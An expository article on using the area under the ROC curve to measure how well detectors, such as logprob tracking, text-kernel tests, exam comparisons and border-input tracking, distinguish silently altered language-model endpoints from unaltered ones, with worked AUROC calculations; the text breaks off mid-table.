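# The area under the ROC curve as a measure of how well detectors separate altered from unaltered language models

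## Altered models, detectors and scores

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a score separates two groups of cases. Radar engineers devised the curve during the Second World War, and psychology, medicine and machine learning later adopted it. When the AUROC is used to study changes in language models, each case is a comparison between two models. In an unaltered case, both are the same model, while in an altered case, one is the original and the other is a modified copy. A detector gives each case a score, and by convention a higher score means more evidence of alteration. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered case scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, with ties counting as half.

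Such detectors are useful because most people who rely on a large language model never have a copy of it. They use an API (application programming interface) to send text to an endpoint, an internet address for a model that a company runs on its own machines, and get text back. The company can change what it runs there without changing the endpoint's name.

### What counts as an alteration

A language model consists mainly of weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training. Several alterations change the weights directly. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples and typically shifts all the weights a little. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) instead trains a small set of added matrices, which takes fewer computing resources and usually changes the model less. Pruning sets a fraction of the weights to zero. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, for instance in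 8 bits each rather than 16, to save memory. Experimenters also add random noise to every weight, mostly because they can set the size of the change exactly.

Other alterations leave the weights unchanged. A provider can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede whatever the user types. It can also serve a different model under the old name. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that such substitution can save the provider money, because a model with 70 billion weights costs much less to run than one with 405 billion, and a customer who sees only text may not notice. A provider may also divert requests to a less busy variant at peak times.

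In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) count any systematic difference in the distribution of outputs as an alteration, even one caused by new chips or a new version of the serving software, because it can break an application or an experiment whatever its origin. The usual health checks do not detect such differences. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that an endpoint can have perfect uptime and normal response times while its weights, quantization or routing change.

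Three groups have an interest in knowing whether a language model has been altered. Developers build products on an endpoint and want no sudden regressions. Researchers want others to be able to repeat their experiments. Regulators assess a model once and then assume that the company keeps serving the same one.

That last assumption is hard to check from outside. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that materially affects a model's behaviour and that the provider does not disclose. They examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offer dated or versioned names, but only five document a name that stays fixed to one version. None publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one its safety documentation describes.

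It is uncertain how often providers change the models behind their endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. They had asked providers about some earlier suspicions, but xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. So nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 changes were real. To measure a detector's accuracy, experimenters have to alter models themselves so that they know which ones changed.

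### A change that ordinary testing missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that Anthropic itself took weeks to diagnose. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. By then there were two other bugs. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so the answer to a question in English could contain a Thai word. The other, caused by a compiler fault, sometimes excluded the most probable token.

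Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial deployments to small groups did not capture the degradation that users were reporting. Anthropic said this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so benchmark results barely change, and partly because the company had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The symptoms also differed between hardware platforms, which made the complaints look random. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load.

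A smaller alteration followed in April 2026, when Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its programming tool to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes several weeks of internal testing that showed no regression. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. The new line was one of three changes to the tool that spring, and Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

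Subtle alterations are difficult for any detector to identify because their effect may be no larger than the variation that an unaltered model produces.

### Logprobs and inference noise

Part of that scatter is deliberate. A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

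P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which users can often set. The software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. With only two tokens, whose logits are 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the software always takes the most likely token.

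A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at T = 1, so changing the temperature does not affect it. In this example, the logprobs are −0.31 for the first token and −1.31 for the second. Logprobs are much more informative than text because they show how likely each token was, not just which one was drawn.

An unchanged served model can return different logprobs when it receives the same prompt twice, so a detector cannot treat every difference as proof of a change. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order of additions affects the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch influences how the chip divides up its sums. The logits for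 one user's prompt therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) adopts the same explanation for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. In commercial services, successive requests may also run on different chips.

The differences are tiny, but they can change the text. Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a model from the Qwen family at temperature 0, where sampling adds no randomness, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". With arithmetic routines rewritten so that batch size doesn't affect their results, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

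Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the noise in token probabilities for four models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. The noise was similar in size across models and chips. It was largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. However, taking the logarithm magnifies small absolute differences near 0. A change in probability from 0.001 to 0.002 shifts the logprob by 0.69, while a change from 0.500 to 0.501 shifts it by only 0.002. The input to a detector that uses the logprobs of unlikely tokens can therefore be noisier than the raw probabilities suggest.

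A test of exact equality therefore raises an alarm for nearly every endpoint, altered or not. The rewritten routines would fix this, but they slow the server, and an outside auditor cannot make a provider install them. In an unoptimised trial by Thinking Machines, a job that otherwise took 26 seconds took 42 to 55 seconds with the routines. The auditor therefore needs a graded score that measures how far apart two sets of outputs are, and must check whether that distance exceeds what noise alone would produce.

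The same physical cause can produce either noise or an alteration. If an endpoint spreads its requests at random over two kinds of chip, the resulting scatter is inference noise. If the provider moves the whole endpoint from one kind to the other, the logprobs may shift permanently, and under Chauvin and colleagues' definition, that is a change worth detecting.

### What the detector can see

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, sort detectors by the access they need. Black-box detectors use only text, grey-box detectors also use logprobs, and white-box detectors use the model's weights or its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer).

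Anyone with the weights of both models could find an edited weight by comparing the files, without statistics, but the comparison would miss a new system prompt or a routing error. Outsiders rarely have both sets of weights. If the original model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, an auditor can run it independently but still sees only the outputs of the copy that a company serves.

Text is always available, but it can be a weak signal. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers on 10,000 outputs from each version of four models to tell the original from a quantized copy. Accuracy stayed at chance level, between 48 and 52 per cent. Classifiers of the same design had reached about 98 per cent in earlier work on telling different models apart, so the method was sound, and quantization left too little trace in the wording. Text-only detection could still work, because the result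 depends heavily on the prompts. The black-box method of Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues looks for prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token, so that a very small change to the model can change which one ranks first.

Logprobs give a stronger signal where providers offer them. In 2025 Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tried every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23 per cent) returned logprobs, and only for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. Providers can also withdraw access. Cai and colleagues note that several major companies removed or restricted a related feature after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full set of logits.

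### From scores to a curve

A score on its own does not settle whether to raise an alarm. For that somebody has to choose a threshold, and the detector then reports an alteration whenever the score passes it. Suppose that an experimenter runs 100 altered and 100 unaltered comparisons and picks a threshold. The counts, invented for illustration, fall into four cells:

| | Score passes the threshold | Score does not pass |
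|---|---|---|
| Altered (100 cases) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Unaltered (100 cases) | 10 false positives | 90 true negatives |

The true positive rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of altered cases that pass the threshold, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of unaltered cases that pass, here 0.10. With a lower threshold, the detector would catch more alterations but also raise more false alarms. Perhaps 92 of the altered cases and 35 of the unaltered ones would pass. A higher threshold would reduce both numbers.

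The ROC curve shows all of these trade-offs at once by plotting the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis at every possible threshold. The curve starts at the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above every score and nothing passes, and ends at the top right, where the threshold is below every score and everything passes. The two settings in the example contribute the points (0.10, 0.80) and (0.35, 0.92). A good detector's curve climbs steeply at first because many altered cases pass before any unaltered ones do.

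The AUROC is the area under this curve. It depends only on how the scores rank the cases, not on their units. This makes it suitable for comparing detectors whose scores measure different things, such as a distance between logprobs or a difference in exam results.

An AUROC of 1 means that every altered case scored above every unaltered one, so some threshold catches all the alterations with no false alarms. At 0.5, an altered case is as likely to score below an unaltered case as above it. A value below 0.5 means that altered cases tend to score lower, and reversing the sign of the score turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. The cause is often the scoring convention. Many detectors also output a p-value, which is smaller when the evidence of change is stronger, so using p-values as scores without reversing them inverts the result. A value only slightly below 0.5, such as 0.48 from a few dozen cases,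 more likely means that the detector cannot detect the alteration at all and the estimate fell below 0.5 by chance.

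## How the two sets of scores are produced

Computing an AUROC for a change detector requires many altered and many unaltered comparisons, and experimenters have to create both. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues did this on a large scale to test logprob tracking, which compares the logprobs of the first output token. They modified open-weight models by graded amounts and collected many outputs from every original and every modified copy. They then repeatedly drew two small groups of outputs and computed one score from each pair. They tested two text-based detectors the same way, so the three AUROCs are comparable.

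### Making the variants

Chauvin and colleagues knew of no existing set of modifications graded by size, so they built their own benchmark, TinyChange. It takes one original model and produces 58 modified copies, or variants, of five kinds:

| Modification | What sets its strength | Range | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Training steps, one example per step | 1 to 512 | 10 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) | Training steps, one example per step | 1 to 512 | 10 |
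| Pruning the smallest weights | Fraction of weights removed | 1/1,024 to 1 | 11 |
| Pruning weights at random | Fraction of weights removed | 1/1,024 to 1 | 11 |
| Adding random noise | Standard deviation of the noise | 1/32,768 to 1 | 16 |

Within each kind, the strength doubles from one variant to the next. The fine-tuned variants, for example, have trained on 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 conversations. Doubling covers a wide range with few variants and shows, to within a factor of two, the weakest change that a detector can find. The most heavily pruned variant has no weights left and cannot work. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 variants in this way from five models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights (Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 3 1B, Phi-3 Mini, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B).

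Chauvin and colleagues chose fine-tuning examples that would make the change hard to detect. The examples are single exchanges with GPT-4 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between users and many different models. The five original models already write in a style much like GPT-4's, so training on its answers changes them little. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, was also very low, at one millionth. Chauvin and colleagues considered such a small change realistic because most changes to commercial models are probably subtle too.

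The real change can be smaller than the stated strength suggests, because TinyChange modifies and runs its models in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, for example, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. The weakest noise has a standard deviation of about 0.00003, so rounding returns a weight near 0.02 to its old value about 19 times in 20. The weakest noise variants therefore differ from the original mainly in their smallest weights.

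Customers have reason to worry about quantized models and edited system prompts, but TinyChange contains neither, so a detector's AUROC on this benchmark is not direct evidence of how well it detects them. To test a later detector, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues kept the same five kinds of modification but extended the benchmark to nine models and a wider range of strengths. Fine-tuning ran for up to 4,096 steps, the smallest pruned fraction was about one weight in a million, and the weakest noise had a standard deviation of about one billionth.

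### Collecting outputs with other traffic in the batch

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues then sampled all 295 models, the five originals and their 290 variants, collecting 10,000 outputs per prompt from each. Logprob tracking had 16 candidate prompts, and the two text-based detectors had 25 and 100, so the pools held about 416 million outputs in total. Logprob tracking needs only one prompt at a time, and after comparing all 16, they chose the shortest, the single letter "x".

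For logprob tracking, the experimenters had to add inference noise deliberately. On one machine, most software that runs language models gives identical results for identical batches. If the experimenters had sent the same test prompts repeatedly, with nothing else in the batch, the original model would have returned the same logprobs each time, and every unaltered score would have been exactly 0. A variant whose logprobs differed only in the last decimal place would have scored higher, so the AUROC would have been 1 for almost any alteration, however small. On a commercial endpoint, other users' requests share the batch and introduce noise, so the same detector could have done much worse.

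The experimenters mixed the 16 test prompts with 48 random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, shuffled them, and ran all 64 together in vLLM, a program for serving models. They recorded the logprobs of the first output token and repeated the process with new random prompts until they had 10,000 samples. The variants' batches also contained random prompts, so noise affected both sides of each comparison.

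The text-based detectors did not need this treatment because they sample at temperatures above 0, where the randomness of drawing tokens far exceeds the inference noise.

Mixed traffic reproduces only some of the noise on a real endpoint. All the sampling ran on NVIDIA H100 chips, whereas a commercial service may send successive requests to different types of hardware. Scores for unaltered models are therefore likely to be lower and less scattered in the laboratory than on a live service.

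### Drawing 1,000 scores of each kind

Once the pools exist, producing a score is quick. For an unaltered case, a program randomly draws two groups of 10 outputs from the original model's pool. For an altered case, it draws one group from the original's pool and the other from a variant's. It then computes the detector's statistic, a single number, from the two groups. If a detector uses several prompts, each group contains 10 outputs per prompt.

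Chauvin and colleagues repeated the original/original comparison 1,000 times for each original model and the original/variant comparison 1,000 times for each variant. They computed one ROC curve and one AUROC for each variant from its 1,000 altered scores and its original's 1,000 unaltered scores, which all 58 variants of that original share. For each detector, the benchmark has 5,000 unaltered and 290,000 altered scores in total.

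The 1,000 unaltered scores are not fully independent. Together they use 20,000 outputs per prompt from a pool of 10,000, so some outputs must appear in more than one comparison.

The AUROC also depends on the number of outputs per side. Averages over 100 outputs are less noisy than averages over 10, so a detector that works at all will usually separate the two sets of scores better with more outputs. In the later experiments, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used 50 outputs from the original on one side and usually 10 on the other, so these AUROCs are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

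In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) had already compared a model with itself to learn how much scores vary by chance. They drew both groups of samples from the original model 1,000 times and recorded the statistic each time. Their p-value was the share of these 1,000 scores that were at least as large as the score being tested.

An auditor who cannot draw thousands of extra outputs can use a permutation test instead. The auditor pools the 20 outputs from a single comparison, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of 10 and recomputes the statistic. If both sides come from the same model, the original statistic should look like those from the random splits. Logprob tracking uses this test to decide whether an individual comparison shows a change. The ROC curve uses the raw statistics directly, so it does not require the test.

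### The logprob tracking statistic

Each request in logprob tracking asks for one token of output and returns a short list of likely tokens with their logprobs. Let xⱼᵢ be the logprob of token i in request j to the first side, and yⱼᵢ the corresponding value for the second side. With N requests per side and n different tokens across all the responses, the statistic S is:

aᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ xⱼᵢ  and  bᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ yⱼᵢ

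S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

In words, the detector averages each token's logprob on each side, takes the absolute difference between the two averages, and then averages those differences over all the tokens. An invented example with two tokens and three requests per side shows the arithmetic:

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, "The" | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.98 | −1.00 |
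| Original, "A" | −1.40 | −1.45 | −1.35 | −1.40 |
| Variant, "The" | −1.10 | −1.12 | −1.08 | −1.10 |
| Variant, "A" | −1.60 | −1.65 | −1.55 | −1.60 |

The averages differ by 0.10 for "The" and by 0.20 for "A", so the altered score is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15. For an unaltered score, suppose three more requests to the original give averages of −1.01 and −1.38. These differ from the averages of the first three requests by 0.01 and 0.02, so the unaltered score is 0.015.

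The unaltered score is above 0 even though the model has not changed. Absolute differences cannot be negative, so noise in one token cannot cancel noise in another. The scores can still separate altered from unaltered models as long as unaltered scores are usually lower. Noise partly cancels within each side, because the detector averages the requests before it compares the sides. If the noise in successive requests is independent, averaging 10 of them reduces its typical size to about a third.

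Each response lists only the most probable tokens, so a token near the bottom of the list may appear in one response and be missing from the next. For the missing logprob, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues substitute the lowest logprob in the response that lacks the token. They call this choice conservative because the missing value cannot be higher than that.

The rule can hide most of a large shift. If a token's logprob falls from −1.40 in the original to −5.00 in the variant, and the lowest logprob in the variant's list is −1.60, the detector records a difference of 0.20 instead of 3.60.

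The rule can also inflate a score slightly. Suppose the endpoint in the example returns only two tokens per request, and the variant's second response contains "In" at −1.63 instead of "A". The filled-in value for "A" in that response is −1.63. "In" becomes a third token, and its value has to be filled in for the five other requests. Its average, based mostly on filled-in values, is −1.40 for the original and about −1.59 for the variant, and the score rises from 0.150 to 0.162. The same rule applies to original/original comparisons, so tokens that appear in only some responses can raise those scores too.

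One score with the prompt "x" takes 20 requests, which use about 28 input tokens and 20 output tokens, far fewer than text-based detectors need.

### Comparing whole texts

The detector that Gao and colleagues proposed works on text alone. It asks whether texts from two different sides resemble each other less than texts from the same side do. The measure of resemblance is a kernel, a function that takes two texts and returns a similarity. Theirs is related to the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ. The kernel counts the positions at which two completions have the same token:

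k(y, y′) = number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ

The statistic is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two models. It adds the average similarity within each side and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sides:

MMD = (average k within side 1) + (average k within side 2) − 2 × (average k between sides)

Suppose the original produces "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the variant produces "the dog sat" and "a dog sat". Each word counts as one token. The original's two completions agree in two positions, and so do the variant's. The four pairs with one completion from each side agree in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The score is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If both sides come from the same model, all three averages tend towards the same value and the score is close to 0, though it can fall slightly below 0 by chance.

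Gao and colleagues also considered a simpler kernel that counts only identical completions. Given enough samples, it can detect any difference between two models. But a small sample of 50-token completions may contain no identical pairs, which leaves the statistic with nothing to count. The Hamming kernel also counts partial matches, so it gets more information from a small sample.

Its weakness is that it considers each position separately. Suppose one model writes "red car" half the time and "blue bus" half the time, while another writes "red bus" and "blue car" equally often. At each position, both models use each word with the same frequency, so their true MMD is 0 even though they never write the same phrase. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but in their trials the common alterations usually also changed how often tokens appeared at individual positions.

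For the comparison with logprob tracking, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues kept Gao and colleagues' settings of 25 prompts, up to 50 tokens per completion and a temperature of 1. The detector compares only completions of the same prompt. With 10 completions per prompt on each side, one score requires 500 completions.

### Comparing exam results

Another approach is to give both models the same exam. MMLU is a well-known set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. To limit the cost, Chauvin and colleagues used only the 100 questions on abstract algebra. Each model answered every question 10 times at a temperature of 0.1, so a single score took 2,000 answers. The statistic has the same form as the one for logprobs:

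S = (1/100) Σ |accuracy of side 1 on question p − accuracy of side 2 on question p|

Taking the difference question by question prevents gains from cancelling losses. If a variant goes from 2 correct answers out of 10 to 8 on one question and from 8 to 2 on another, its overall accuracy stays the same. The statistic still reflects the change because accuracy on each question differs by 0.6.

Scoring the exam by accuracy discards much of what the models produce. If the original always answers a question with B and the variant always answers with C, but the correct answer is D, both have an accuracy of 0 and the statistic shows no difference. Questions that both models always answer correctly also show no difference.

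### Border inputs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues reduced the cost of text-based detection by using border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest logit. At a temperature close to 0, a model answers an ordinary prompt with the same first token every time, but it answers a border input with each of the tied tokens about equally often.

A tiny change in the weights can break an exact tie between two tokens, and a low temperature magnifies the effect. If the change raises one token's logit by 0.01, that token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 50 to only 50.25 per cent. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99 per cent, so a few requests are enough to detect the change.

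*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* analyzes small changes to the weights theoretically, using a signal-to-noise ratio to measure how detectable they are. As the temperature approaches 0, the ratio falls to 0 if a single token has the highest logit, and it grows without limit if two or more tokens are tied for the highest. The result for ties holds for almost every direction in which the weights could move.

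Computers store logits with limited precision, so two nearly equal logits can round to the same value. Such ties would practically never occur if logits were exact real numbers. Inference noise can also swap the order of two close logits from one request to the next. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the many border inputs they found to these two causes. As with logprob tracking, they mixed simulated traffic into their laboratory batches.

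The detector B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) searches for border inputs by sending each candidate prompt three times at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that produce more than one first token. Three attempts will miss a border input a quarter of the time if its two possible first tokens are equally likely, but a fourth would reduce the number of requests the search needs only if more than 75 per cent of the candidates were border inputs. In the laboratory, 20,000 very short prompts per model yielded between 105 and 1,182 border inputs, or 0.5 to 6 per cent. One model, OLMo 2, began every answer with the same token, so the experimenters used its second token instead.

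Each new model requires a new search for border inputs, because the border inputs of one model are almost useless for finding those of another. On commercial endpoints, the odds that a prompt was a border input were 2.4 times as high if it was also a border input on another provider's copy of the same model, but only 1.07 times as high if it was a border input on a different model.

In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin searched for border inputs on 93 commercial endpoints. The number of requests needed to find one approached a limit as the temperature fell towards 0, but the results at exactly 0 differed from that limit, which does not fit the theory. Chauvin suspects that providers treat a temperature of 0 as a special case, but considers the size of the jump unexplained.

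### From a yes-or-no test to a score

B3IT's own test gives only a yes or a no. It compares the tokens that a border input produced when monitoring began with the tokens it produces now, and reports a change if any token appears in one set but not the other. This rule is sensible when a tie collapses, because one of the original tokens then disappears.

This kind of test has no adjustable threshold, so it gives only one pair of true and false positive rates. Those rates may also be poor when there are few samples. If an unaltered model's output on a border input is evenly split between two tokens, three new requests will all return the same token a quarter of the time, and the test will raise a false alarm. With five such border inputs, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 76 per cent.

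To draw a full ROC curve, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answer with the total variation distance between the two sets of outputs. Let pᵢ be the share of token i in the reference outputs and qᵢ its share in the new ones:

TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no token in common. Suppose 50 reference outputs contain "The" 25 times and "A" 25 times. If three new outputs contain "The" twice and "A" once, the distance is about 0.17. If all three are "The", the distance is 0.5.

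With a single border input, this score would often fail to separate the two groups, because a variant that always answers "The" scores 0.5 every time and the unaltered model scores 0.5 a quarter of the time. The experimenters therefore averaged the distance over five border inputs, with 50 reference outputs and three new outputs for each. If all five inputs are evenly split, the unaltered model's expected average is 0.25, and its average reaches 0.5 only about once in 1,000 comparisons. Each distance in this example is either 0.17 or 0.5, so the average of five can take only six values, and many cases receive the same score.

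## Computing the area step by step

Once every comparison has a score, a program can compute the AUROC with simple arithmetic in either of two ways. It can compare each score for an altered model with each score for an unaltered model and calculate how often the altered model's score is higher. It can also sort the scores, lower a threshold through them and add up the area under the ROC curve. Both methods give the same result if the program handles equal scores correctly.

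Suppose five unaltered comparisons score 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.07, and five altered comparisons score 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.12. The two groups overlap, and both contain a score of 0.04.

### Counting pairs

The definition of the AUROC translates directly into a procedure. With n₁ altered and n₀ unaltered cases, it reads:

```
count = 0
for each altered score a:
    for each unaltered score u:
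        if a > u: count = count + 1
        if a = u: count = count + 0.5
area = count / (n₁ × n₀)
```

In the example there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs:

| Altered score | Unaltered scores below it | Unaltered scores equal to it | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.06 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.09 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The counts add up to 21.5, so the AUROC is 21.5 / 25 = 0.86. Three pairs add nothing to the total because the altered score of 0.04 is below two unaltered scores and the altered score of 0.06 is below one. The tie at 0.04 adds only 0.5.

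### Sweeping the threshold

The other method is to draw the ROC curve by lowering the threshold to each distinct score in turn. A case passes if its score is at or above the threshold.

| Threshold | Altered cases passing | Unaltered cases passing | True positive rate | False positive rate | Area added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
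| 0.08 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.06 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.04 | 5 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 0.03 | 5 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The curve rises without adding area when only an altered case passes, and moves 0.2 to the right, adding a rectangle, when only an unaltered case passes. At a threshold of 0.04, one case of each kind passes, so the curve slopes from (0.4, 0.8) to (0.6, 1.0). The strip below that slope is a trapezoid with an average height of 0.9 and an area of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The areas of the five strips add up to 0.86.

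Each strip in this example belongs to one unaltered case. The strip at 0.07 is 0.6 high because three of the five altered scores are higher than 0.07, so it represents three of the 25 pairs. The five strips represent 3, 4, 4.5, 5 and 5 pairs, which again add up to 21.5. The strips cover the same 25 comparisons as the pair table, but group them by unaltered case instead of by altered case.

The argument works for any data. Suppose that a altered cases and u unaltered cases share one score, and that A altered cases score higher. The strip at that score has a width of u/n₀ and an average height of (A + a/2)/n₁, so its area is u(A + a/2)/(n₁n₀). In the pair count, each of those u unaltered cases has A altered cases above it and a altered cases level with it, and therefore contributes A + a/2. The totals match at every score. In pseudocode, the sweep is:

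```
sort all cases by score, highest first
A = 0
total = 0
for each distinct score, from highest to lowest:
    a = number of altered cases with this score
    u = number of unaltered cases with this score
    total = total + u × (A + a / 2)
    A = A + a
area = total / (n₁ × n₀)
```

The threshold has to stop at every distinct score. If it stops only at round values, all the scores between two neighbouring values pass together and count as ties. With thresholds of 0.10, 0.05 and 0 in the example, the curve has corners only at (0, 0.2), (0.4, 0.8) and (1, 1), and the area is 0.74 instead of 0.86.

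### Ranks and the Mann–Whitney statistic

Statisticians know the pair count as U, the statistic of the Mann–Whitney test, which examines whether values in one group tend to exceed values in another. The test is also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, because U can come from ranks without any pairwise comparison. Rank all the scores from lowest to highest, give tied scores the average of the ranks they occupy, and add up the ranks of the altered cases to get R. Then:

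U = R − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2  and  AUROC = U / (n₁n₀)

In the example, the two scores of 0.04 occupy ranks 3 and 4, so each gets the average rank of 3.5. The altered models' scores have ranks 3.5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, which add up to 36.5. Subtracting 5 × 6 / 2 = 15 gives U = 21.5, and dividing by 5 × 5 = 25 gives an area of 0.86.

The subtraction removes the effect of comparing altered cases with each other. For example, the altered score of 0.06 has rank 6 because four unaltered scores lie below it and it is the second-lowest altered score. Only the four unaltered scores count toward U. The positions of the altered cases within their own group are always 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n₁, which add up to n₁(n₁ + 1)/2 whatever the scores are.

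The link between the curve and the test was recognised after both were in use. Psychologists already knew that the area equals the share of correct answers when a person receives two stimuli, one containing a signal and the other pure noise, and has to pick the one with the signal. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, credit Bamber (1975), in *The area above the ordinal dominance graph*, with recognising that this probability is closely related to the quantity in the Mann–Whitney test. They explained the result to radiologists, who were using ROC curves to judge imaging systems. The equality holds whatever the shape of either group's distribution, which is useful for detectors because their scores can have almost any distribution.

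Hanley and McNeil checked the equality on real ratings. One reader had rated CT images from 109 neurological patients, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Pairing each normal patient with each abnormal one makes 2,958 pairs. The count was 2,642, or 0.893 of the pairs, and the areas of the trapezoids under the ROC curve added up to exactly the same value.

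Each group has its own U, and the two always add up to n₁n₀. Some statistical programs report the smaller U because printed significance tables use it. In the example, that is the unaltered group's U of 3.5, which gives an incorrect area of 0.14 when divided by 25. Always taking the larger U avoids this mistake but can never give an area below 0.5, even for a detector that tends to score unaltered models higher than altered ones.

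### What sorting saves

Comparing all pairs takes n₁ × n₀ steps, while sorting N scores takes roughly N × log₂ N. With 1,000 altered and 1,000 unaltered scores, as in the logprob tracking experiments, comparing all pairs takes one million steps and sorting takes about 22,000. A computer does either in well under a second, so the choice hardly matters for a single variant.

The difference in speed between pair counting and sorting matters when the area is computed many times. Chauvin and colleagues recalculated their averages on 10,000 resampled versions of the data to find out how certain those averages were. With 290 variants, pair counting would take 2.9 trillion comparisons for each detector, while sorting would take about 64 billion steps.

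Pair counting can also run out of memory if a program stores the result of every comparison before adding them up. Pooling one detector's 290,000 scores from altered models and 5,000 from unaltered models gives 1.45 billion pairs, which take up 1.45 gigabytes at one byte each. The sorted list has only 295,000 entries. Pair counting is still useful as a check because its code is short, which makes mistakes easy to spot.

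### Tied scores

Averages of logprobs can take so many values that they rarely tie, but ties are common with the border-input detector B3IT, whose score can take only a few values.

Suppose a border input has two equally likely tokens, the reference is exact, and each test uses three new tokens. An unaltered model then scores 1/2 in a quarter of tests and 1/6 in the rest. If the two tokens are no longer equally likely in the altered model and it always returns the same one, it scores 1/2 in every test.

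A random altered case therefore scores higher than a random unaltered one with probability 3/4, and the two tie with probability 1/4. The AUROC is 3/4 + ½ × 1/4 = 0.875. Calculating the area under the ROC curve directly gives the same answer. The curve joins (0, 0), (0.25, 1) and (1, 1) with straight lines, so the area below it is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875.

Counting ties as wins for the altered case, or as losses, would change the result a good deal:

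| Ties count as | Ten-score example | B3IT with one prompt | Detector that gives every case the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
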